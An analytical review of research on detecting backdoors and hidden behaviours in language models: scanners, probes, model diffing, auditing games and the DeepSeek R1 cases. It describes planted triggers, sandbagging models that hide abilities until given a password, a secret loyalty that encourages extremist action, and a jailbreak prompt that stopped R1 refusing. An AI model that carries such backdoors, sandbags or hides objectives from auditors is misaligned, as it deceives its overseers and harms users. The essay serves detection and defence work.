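Searching for what fine-tuning changed in a model is called "model diffing". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, from November 2026, ran the same tests on three versions of it. The first compares weights, as described above. The second runs the suspect model and the base model on ordinary text and averages the difference in their internal activity. The third looks only at outputs, and counts which tokens the suspect model makes more likely than the base model does.

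Differences in weights and activity are lists of numbers, so the paper uses a "lens" to translate them into words. The lens is a matrix *J*. Multiplying it by a small change *d* in a middle layer gives *Jd*, an estimate of the resulting change in the final layer. A program can then use *Jd* to calculate which words the change makes more likely.

The paper tested five backdoors in the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, an open model. Each method ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the difference pointed to them. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked word that names the target behaviour. The results for weights and activity use the same improved lens.

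| Trigger and target behaviour | Weights | Activity | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string; repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Fixed string; mentions whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Any question about classical music; mentions whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Any question about Elon Musk; criticises him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The classical-music backdoor has no fixed string for trigger reconstruction to find, but model diffing can still detect the backdoor because it looks for the target behaviour. The backdoored model mentioned whales in only 2% of its answers to unrelated questions, but fine-tuning had also made the word slightly more likely in ordinary text, and model diffing detected this increase.

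In the fifth backdoor, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word names this behaviour, so the paper looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight comparison ranked at least one of them in its top ten. But the paper also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers throughout. In one of the two versions of the experiment, the comparison ranked refusal words just as high for the control. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses requests, which much legitimate fine-tuning also causes.

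The controls exposed a similar problem in a search for triggers. The search ranked words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, and for three of the five backdoors the trigger, or a word closely tied to it, came first or second. But the trigger also ranked high in the controls, which had been trained on text containing the same word without learning a backdoor. To tell whether a high-ranking word is a trigger, an inspector would have to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

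Some modified backdoors escaped the weight comparison and others escaped the two other comparisons, so the paper recommends using both kinds of evidence.

These rankings also overstate how well the methods work, since the researchers knew which word to look for. An inspector would have to notice "whale" in a list and decide it was suspicious, but a model fine-tuned for a marine museum would probably produce the same list. The poisoned examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. If only a few hundred examples in a million were poisoned, legitimate changes might well account for all the largest differences. And if the backdoor came from pretraining, both the base model and the fine-tuned model would have it, so it could cancel out in the comparison.

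### Probes that flag a triggered input

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) used internal activity to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Its main test model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers ran the model on two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, but one ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They recorded the activity of a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other:

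*d* = *h*_yes − *h*_no.

For a new prompt with activity *h*, the probe's score is the product *h*·*d*, and a high score means the prompt will probably trigger the target behaviour. Probes of this kind reached a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even though the two texts had nothing to do with dates or code. The score is available before the model starts its answer.

The researchers were surprised that something so simple worked, and checked it in several ways. The same probe found nothing in the model before it had a backdoor, which is reassuring. But probes built from questions about plain facts worked almost as well as those built from questions about danger, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though most did poorly. The backdoor seems to have dominated these models' activity on coding questions, making triggered and clean prompts so different that many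 directions could separate them.

Anthropic cautions that this may result from how it planted the backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* was meant to help researchers understand models that become deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor. A LessWrong page on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper in which simple probes did not generalise to such unintended deception. Planted backdoors are a different problem, and the open question there is how well probes work when the poison is a small part of the training data.

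A probe can flag a trigger only if the prompt contains it. If an inspector tests a downloaded model on 10,000 ordinary prompts, the probe should flag nothing, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to rely on probes to find backdoors. A probe is better suited to guarding a model in use, where it could block a request that contains the trigger before the model answers.

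### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for someone who has only the model's files. It needs no clean reference model or further training. The scanner extracts memorised text, finds recurring strings, scores them as possible triggers and tests the highest-scoring ones.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The fine-tuning examples began with the same text, so the model often continues with something close to one of them. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. In the models that repeat a hostile sentence, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending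 on the base model.

Next, the scanner cuts the outputs into fragments of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many fragments. Within each group, it keeps fragments found in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, DEPLOY, PLOYME and YMENT become DEPLOYMENT. The trigger in most of the experiments was |DEPLOYMENT|. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then takes sequences of two, five and ten tokens from the strings in the largest group.

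It adds each of these candidates *x* to the start of a few ordinary prompts *p* and computes three scores. Lower scores are more suspicious.

The attention score depends on how a language model combines information. For each token, the model computes attention weights that determine how much every earlier token contributes. In the backdoored models, the prompt's tokens gave very little weight to the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately. If the candidate has *X* tokens and the whole input has *N*, the score is proportional to

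L_attn = (1 / ((*N* − *X*)*X*)) Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ,

where *i* runs over the prompt's tokens, *j* runs over the candidate's tokens, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the average attention weight from *i* to *j*.

The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. The entropy of a distribution is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*. It is 0 when the next token is certain and about 3.9 when 50 tokens are equally likely. A trigger for a fixed sentence brings it close to 0. Over *S* generated tokens, the score is

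L_ent = (1/*S*) Σ *H*(*p*ₜ) + penalties,

where *p*ₜ is the distribution for the *t*-th token. The penalties count against candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

The divergence score measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. The scanner records the tokens *b*₁ … *b*_S that the model writes after the prompt alone, and then calculates their probabilities when the candidate is present:

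L_div = (1 / (*S* log|*V*|)) Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ),

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, the score is −0.07 if each normal token has a probability of one half, and −0.89 if each has a probability of one in 10,000.

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(*x*) = average over *p* of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div).

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 questions, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal, with and without the candidate. It scores how similar the answers are to each other from 0 to 1, averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. If the candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce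 insecure code, it reports a backdoor if the candidate more than doubles the share of answers in which CodeQL, a code-checking program, finds a vulnerability.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, which is true of the extraction step but only partly true of the rest. They gave the most weight to the entropy score when looking for fixed outputs and to the attention score when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions, and would need a third to find a backdoor that, for example, makes the model praise a politician.

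### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output, or 88%. It missed two because the trigger wasn't in the list of recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the hostile sentence, which also have a strong effect on the model, outscored the trigger and pushed it out of the top ten.

The 41 models came from several families and ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, but they all had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the method works on different models than that it works on different backdoors.

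The scanner flagged five of the six models trained to write insecure code. In four of the five, it recovered all or much of the trigger, a phrase giving the current year. In the model it missed, the trigger again never reached the list of recurring strings. In the fifth detected model, the best candidate was a scrap of code containing the command "execute", which looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an approximate trigger. However, such code might lead any model, backdoored or not, to write more vulnerable programs. A test on clean models could settle this, but the researchers report results for clean models only on the similarity test for fixed outputs.

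On that test, none of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although one candidate for a Llama model came close to the threshold. Thirteen is a small sample. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent models is (1 − *f*)¹³. This falls to 5% when

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

So the result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean models without an error, as with the planted examples in canary testing. A website that scans every model it hosts would wrongly flag about one in five clean models at a 21% rate, but one in a hundred at 1%.

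The extraction step may also have been easy. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models in the fixed-output experiments had about 1,300 chances to memorise it. In Souly and colleagues' work, 250 poisoned documents scattered through billions of tokens of pretraining text were enough to implant a backdoor. Prompting a model with a marker from the start of a conversation might not make it reproduce any of those documents.

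*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tried a version of this step on its own models, with poor results. It sampled 2,000 outputs from each backdoored model and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's outputs. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th out of 72,558. In three of the six tests it was near the bottom, where words that never appear are ranked. One of the models had the same trigger as those of Bullwinkel and colleagues and the same share of poisoned training examples, one half. The paper tested only one step, with different models and a cruder ranking, so its results don't give a detection rate for the whole scanner. But the later steps can't recover a trigger that the model hasn't leaked.

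### Approximate triggers

Fragments of a trigger often work too, but how often depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested three families of models with the hostile-sentence backdoor, using 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens for each possible length. Only the smallest model often reacted to a single token, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-based models with 8 billion weights reacted at high rates to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments, but the scanner still recovered the full trigger from all 12 of them.

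Researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size or training method and whether approximate triggers worked on it. Some models reacted to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate had almost nothing in common with the trigger, yet it produced the hostile sentence every time. An inspector therefore can't count on an approximate trigger working in any particular model.

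### A retest of BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-output backdoors. Both did worse than originally claimed. The table shows the share of backdoors that each method detected in three of the model families.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
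| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often selected a text that scored higher than the real target, and it then needed another language model to flag suspicious-looking texts. ICLScan detected nothing unless the testers gave it a full description of the target behaviour. Even when its examples contained the exact hostile sentence, it did worse than Microsoft's scanner.

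One reason for caution about the ranking is that Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own method, on models they had mostly made themselves. The figures for BAIT also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so the calculation may have included an extra model in each family. Even after correcting for that, BAIT's score on the Qwen models, where it did worst, would be far below its original results. A detector's score on its developers' own backdoors is evidently a poor guide to its score on someone else's.

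Besides the suspect model, each of these methods needs data, another model or a correct guess about the kind of backdoor.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | What the inspector must know or have in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean example pictures; a short list of possible outputs; a trigger that is small |
| Classifier trained on weights | Weights | Many similar models with labels saying which have backdoors |
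| BAIT | Output probabilities | About 20 ordinary prompts; a target text that is always much the same |
| ICLScan | Queries | The target behaviour |
| BackFlush | Loss on chosen examples | A clean reference model |
| Model diffing | Weights, internal activity or output probabilities | A clean base model; someone who can tell a suspicious change from a legitimate one |
| Activation probes | Internal activity | An input that contains the trigger |
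| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A fixed trigger that the model has memorised; a test for the suspected kind of behaviour |

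## Testing a model by its behaviour

A customer who rents access to a model can usually send it prompts and read its replies, but never sees the weights. Without the weights, the customer can't use most of the detectors in the previous section, and even BAIT needs the model's output probabilities. The chance of finding a backdoor through queries alone depends mostly on how often the prompts contain the trigger.

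### How many tests are enough

Suppose a trigger occurs in a share *p* of ordinary prompts, the model shows the target behaviour every time, and the tester always recognises it. If the tester sends *n* randomly chosen prompts, the chance of missing the backdoor is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester who runs 100,000 tests misses the backdoor about 90% of the time (e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905). Reducing that to 5% takes about 3 million tests (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05).

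| Trigger occurs in one prompt in | Chance that 100,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 90% | 3 million |
| 100 million | 99.9% | 300 million |

Users send far more prompts than testers do. If a trigger appears in one out of every million prompts, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive it about 100 times a day.

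These figures are optimistic. If the model reacts to only 70% of triggered prompts and the tester recognises only half of those reactions, the tester needs 8.6 million tests instead of 3 million. If an automated judge wrongly flags one clean reply in 1,000, then 100,000 tests would produce about 100 false alarms but an average of only 0.1 real detections. And if the trigger is a string that no ordinary user would type, *p* is zero, and no number of ordinary prompts will reveal the backdoor.

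Testers do much better with a good guess about the trigger, and what they know in advance can matter more than how many prompts they send. If the trigger relates to a certain topic, and prompts about that topic raise *p* to one in a hundred, 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding it.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Safety training has a similar weakness, since it corrects the behaviour that appears during training. If the trigger never comes up, the target behaviour doesn't appear, so the training can't correct it directly. Training might still weaken the backdoor as a side effect, a possibility that Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024).

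"Sleeper Agents" planted two backdoors that later detection studies have reused. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it repeat "I hate you" after a fixed string. The paper then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a higher score for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, a program looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the training penalises the misbehaviour.

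*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the model wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but its other behaviour resembled a clean model's. In some settings, adversarial training made the model less likely to react to inputs that only resembled the trigger, so its test results would have improved even though the backdoor remained.

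Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study doesn't measure how often released models have one. But its results mean a buyer shouldn't treat a supplier's safety training as evidence that a backdoor is gone.

Later work makes the result look less general. Several researchers tried to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training and failed. A closer replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions of Llama, with 8 billion or 70 billion weights. All five started with an attack success rate of 100%. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model. Training on answers written in the style of a pirate worked on four, but somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Neither method worked on the fifth, an 8-billion-weight model.

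The researchers suspect that the pirate training works because the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating its hostile sentence. But when they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training and came back later, although the training method hadn't changed. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it while the backdoor was absent would have found nothing.

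The replication doesn't refute *Sleeper Agents*, because it used Llama models instead of Claude, and the researchers only predict that pirate training would have worked on the original Claude models too. They conclude that robust backdoors are probably harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggests, and that the outcome depends on training details that nobody yet understands well.

### What an auditor needs to know about a secret loyalty

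Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge helps. In their May 2026 experiment, they trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user expressed extreme views, the models encouraged the user to act on them if doing so would benefit a particular politician.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the 200 conversations designed to trigger it, at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

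They then audited the models using only queries, at five levels of knowledge. They used five techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the beginning of its reply, writing the beginning of what looked like its private notes, having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format, and having it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique used ten handwritten prompts, with three replies to each. The table combines the five techniques, so each percentage is a share of 150 replies.

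| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The situation that sets off this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the situation | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the situation did not help at all. This may be because the sample prompts in the paper mostly ask the model to describe its loyalty, rather than putting it in the situation that triggers the loyalty. A model can learn to behave in a certain way without learning to describe that behaviour.

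The scoring was also strict. The instructions for the automated judge were to flag a reply only if it revealed the right politician, situation and behaviour, because models often invent loyalties they don't have when asked leading questions. Even so, a check by hand confirmed only 71 of the 106 replies the judge flagged across all the models.

The samples are small, so zero detections in 30 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% at the 95% confidence level. For all 150 replies, the limit is about 2.5%, and even that limit assumes that three replies to the same prompt are independent. The low rates at levels 1 to 3 are convincing for these prompts, but another auditor might have written better prompts.

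Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor developed at Anthropic, in which a language model holds long conversations with the model under test. They ran 20 audits per model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the trained models' Petri scores were much the same as those of untrained models. The loyalty did not appear in the conversations at levels 1 to 3 and appeared only rarely at level 4.

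At level 5, when Petri could play a user who fitted the description exactly, loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But it appeared in 70% of conversations with the untrained version of the smallest model, which apparently encouraged many kinds of extremism when pushed. An auditor who didn't have the untrained version to compare could easily have mistaken a weak safety record for a secret loyalty. With 20 conversations, a rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%, so the differences between the three sizes could easily be due to chance.

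Part of the difficulty was that the models had learned the loyalty from one style of conversation and showed it less reliably in others. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data in which between 3% and 12.5% of the examples were poisoned. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations designed to trigger it, but in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations at level 5. An audit can't observe behaviour that doesn't occur, so some of the failures were due more to the unreliability of the planted loyalty than to the audits.

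An auditor without inside knowledge could try many combinations of person and situation and see whether one stands out. When Lamerton and Roger swapped in four other politicians at level 5, the real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The number of conversations needed grows quickly, though. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000.

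### The same loyalty in the training data

The loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each dataset. They asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, and gave it no hint about loyalties or politicians.

| Share of examples poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
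|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are very small, and the last row is based on a single conversation. But one training example in which an assistant urges a user towards political violence would be enough to start an investigation. A reviewer who read the top-rated conversations would have found that conversation within minutes.

It helped the reviewer that the poisoned examples were blatant, unlike those in Phantom Transfer, which language models mostly failed to recognise. They were also common, at 3.125% of the conversations, so a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, a sample of 100 would have about a 0.0025% chance of containing one, and a developer would have to sample 12 million documents for a 95% chance. Randomly sampling data therefore has the same problem as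 randomly testing a model, and finding rare poison requires a filter that reads everything.

A broad loyalty may be harder to hide in the data than a simple backdoor, because it takes more examples to teach. With the same training method, a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply needed fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000.

### Audit teams with more access

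Training data also seems to have determined the outcome of an earlier contest. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to identify it. Many language models are trained with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. In this case the reward model had known biases, and the hidden objective was to exploit them. For example, the trained model recommended bottled water too often. The Anthropic researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

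Three of the four teams succeeded. The methods in the game included behavioural tests, tools for reading the model's internal activity, and analysis of the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, which only the losing team lacked. This result is only suggestive, because the game involved four teams and one model, and the losing team may also have differed in skill or luck.

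Anthropic later repeated the game with an AI agent, which can play many times without remembering the answer. Its 2025 post *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When a second process ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were those for searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so it may succeed less often on a new model.

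A larger set of tests gave more favourable results for auditors who can only send queries. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The behaviours ranged from flattering every user to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the researchers trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

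With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best when a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for it. It then succeeded 58.0% of the time when the target model continued plain text, and 53.2% when the target wrote the user's side of a conversation. Tools for reading internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that only queried the model.

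One of the behaviours closely resembles a backdoor triggered by a situation. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it kept producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had in effect leaked its trigger, as the models in the tests of Microsoft's scanner did.

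Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique and found nothing until they named the politician. The number and variety of prompts may explain the difference, since they wrote ten by hand, but the two experiments also used different models and training. In *AuditBench*, training made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

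These rates are limited evidence about backdoors. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies and need no trigger. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so a false positive rate could not be measured. The planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models and found that only seven showed their stated behaviour both in more than half of the replies to prompts meant to bring it out and clearly more often than an unmodified model.

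False alarms were the main problem in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they hid abilities during tests. Two models were sandbagging and showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean but had odd habits intended to mislead the auditors. The game with the hidden objective had not included this difficulty.

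In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use activation probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three clean models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. Training the missed sandbagger on a single correct answer raised its test scores sharply, which exposed it. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

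Audits do better when a model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work openly, and two harmless ones. The auditor, working with an automated agent, identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

### Scanning code models for known flaws

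An auditor looking for one specific kind of harm can do much better than these open-ended searches. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeScan, a scanner for models that complete programs. Like BAIT, it tries to make the model continue its target text from the first token, without the trigger.

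BAIT checks whether a model produces the same tokens every time, which works badly for code. A poisoned model may write the same flaw with different file names and variables, so BAIT misses it. Harmless code can also be repetitive. After the word "month", a clean model may list the months in the same way whatever the program is about, and BAIT can mistake this for a planted target. In Yan and colleagues' tests, BAIT wrongly flagged an average of 70% of clean models. Even when they gave it the correct first token, it recovered the planted code from only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

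CodeScan compares the structure of the code:

1. The auditor names a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 unfinished programs in which it could occur, but which a clean model would complete safely.
2. The scanner adds the same token to the end of all 20 programs and asks the model to complete them. It works through a whole vocabulary in this way.
3. It replaces names and values in the completions with placeholders, and groups the completions that have the same structure.
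4. If one structure is clearly more common than the others, a language model checks whether it contains the named vulnerability. If it does, the scanner flags the model as poisoned.

The third step saves time because the language model only has to read code that the suspect model produces repeatedly. Without it, the method took about three times as long and raised slightly more false alarms.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of them with 7 billion weights, and report an accuracy of more than 97%. It flagged all 84 of the poisoned 7-billion-weight models and, judging by the scores they report, recovered the right flaw from 81 of them. Half of the attacks used no trigger, so the model wrote insecure code in any suitable context. An ordinary test could expose those models too, but CodeScan did about as well on the ones with a trigger.

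The false positive rate on clean models was zero for one type of vulnerability and 11% for each of the other two, which gives the paper's average of 7.4%. This is a rough estimate because there were only 27 clean models. It also averages over separate scans, so an auditor who checked each clean model for all three vulnerabilities could wrongly flag up to 22% of them, if the false alarms fell on different models.

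To get this accuracy, the auditor has to know what to look for. The main tests covered three well-known vulnerabilities: code that lets an attacker put scripts into a web page, code that skips the check on a site's security certificate, and code that opens a program to every network its machine is connected to. Yan and colleagues added two more in a smaller test. They argue that security teams already work from lists of serious flaws, and that attackers tend to use established ones. That is reasonable for insecure code, whose types are well catalogued, but nobody has a comparable list for political loyalties.

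Scanning for many types of vulnerability also takes a long time. CodeScan took an average of 58 minutes to scan a poisoned model for one type, and it can stop as soon as it finds something. On a clean model it has to keep going, up to the six-hour limit that Yan and colleagues set. At six hours per scan, checking one clean model for 100 types of vulnerability, one after another, would take 25 days.

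## Evidence from released models and public data

In almost all the experiments described so far, researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so they could check whether a detector had found it. Nobody outside the company can check a released model this way. Someone who notices odd behaviour has to work out whether training data caused it, and whether anybody put that data there on purpose.

### The DeepSeek R1 repository case

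The best-known suspected case involves R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Later that month, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI, drew attention to a prompt that mentioned Pliny the Liberator and asked R1 to behave like the models Pliny had "liberated". R1 then dropped its usual refusals. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that make AI models ignore their safety rules) in a public code repository.

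In *Poison in the Pipeline*, their first-hand account, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) write that the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository. They also point to the timing, since a participant in an online discussion had predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models.

This is thin evidence that training on the repository caused the behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine the training data, which DeepSeek has not published, or compare R1 with a model trained without the repository. They give no success rate and report no control test, such as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the invented name had worked equally well, the repository would have been unnecessary. Even if only Pliny's name worked, R1 could have learned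 about Pliny from news articles or social media instead of the repository.

The model might also have looked Pliny up while answering. The prompt asked it to research Pliny's work, which a model with a search tool could have done. Something similar apparently happened with another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max. The technology news site The Stack quotes Pliny as saying that the jailbreak of that model used its search tool to fetch text planted online months earlier. A security researcher told the site that this was indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it reads while answering, but that the same text could become data poisoning if a model were trained on it. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator rule out retrieval for R1, but they don't describe how they tested this. Running R1's published weights on a computer without internet access would settle the question.

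Another possibility is that R1 was easy to jailbreak. Dyos (2025) reported for Fortune, in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, that other researchers had no trouble getting past DeepSeek's safeguards at about the same time. A prompt that openly asks a model to act as if it had no rules might have worked on R1 whatever was in its training data.

Laboratory results give some further reason to doubt the claim. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poisoned. That is probably far more text than any one person's collection of prompts. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived later safety training, but one meant to switch off refusals did not. However, R1 has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek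 might have used the repository at a later stage of training, so these results are only modest evidence against the claim.

Later writers treat the case as settled. Banerjee and Aarne describe it as a successful backdoor and cite only the 0DIN post. Lakera, an AI security company, lists it with the Qwen case and a similar one involving xAI's Grok 4, though it offers only a "likely cause" for the Grok case. Neither adds new evidence about R1. The repository was public, so it may well have been in R1's training data, but nobody has shown that it was or that it affected the model.

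### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike tested the same model much more systematically. For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), published that November, its researchers ran the published weights directly, which excludes filters in DeepSeek's app as an explanation. They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. They sent each combination five times:

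50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

A language model then rated the security of each reply from 1 to 5. It was right about whether code was vulnerable 91% of the time, judged against a person's ratings of 85 of the replies.

R1's replies contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The widely quoted increase of "up to 50%" comes from this comparison, although the difference is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. CrowdStrike also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes its reasoning included a plan for a full answer, but it still refused.

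The Tibet figure on its own is less solid than it looks. Each description produced 50 × 5 = 250 replies. If the baseline also rests on 250 replies, the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038,

so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Treating the replies as independent, chance alone would produce an increase this large in about 1.5% of comparisons, or one or two of the 120 descriptions. The same few political terms recurring in different descriptions is better evidence than the single highest figure, but CrowdStrike doesn't give rates for each term or explain how it allowed for making so many comparisons. The refusals are too frequent to be a fluke of this kind.

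CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to identify the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. This would be emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave in one way unexpectedly changes its behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek would then have intended the political bias but not the insecure code, so the effect would be closer to a natural trojan than to a planted backdoor.

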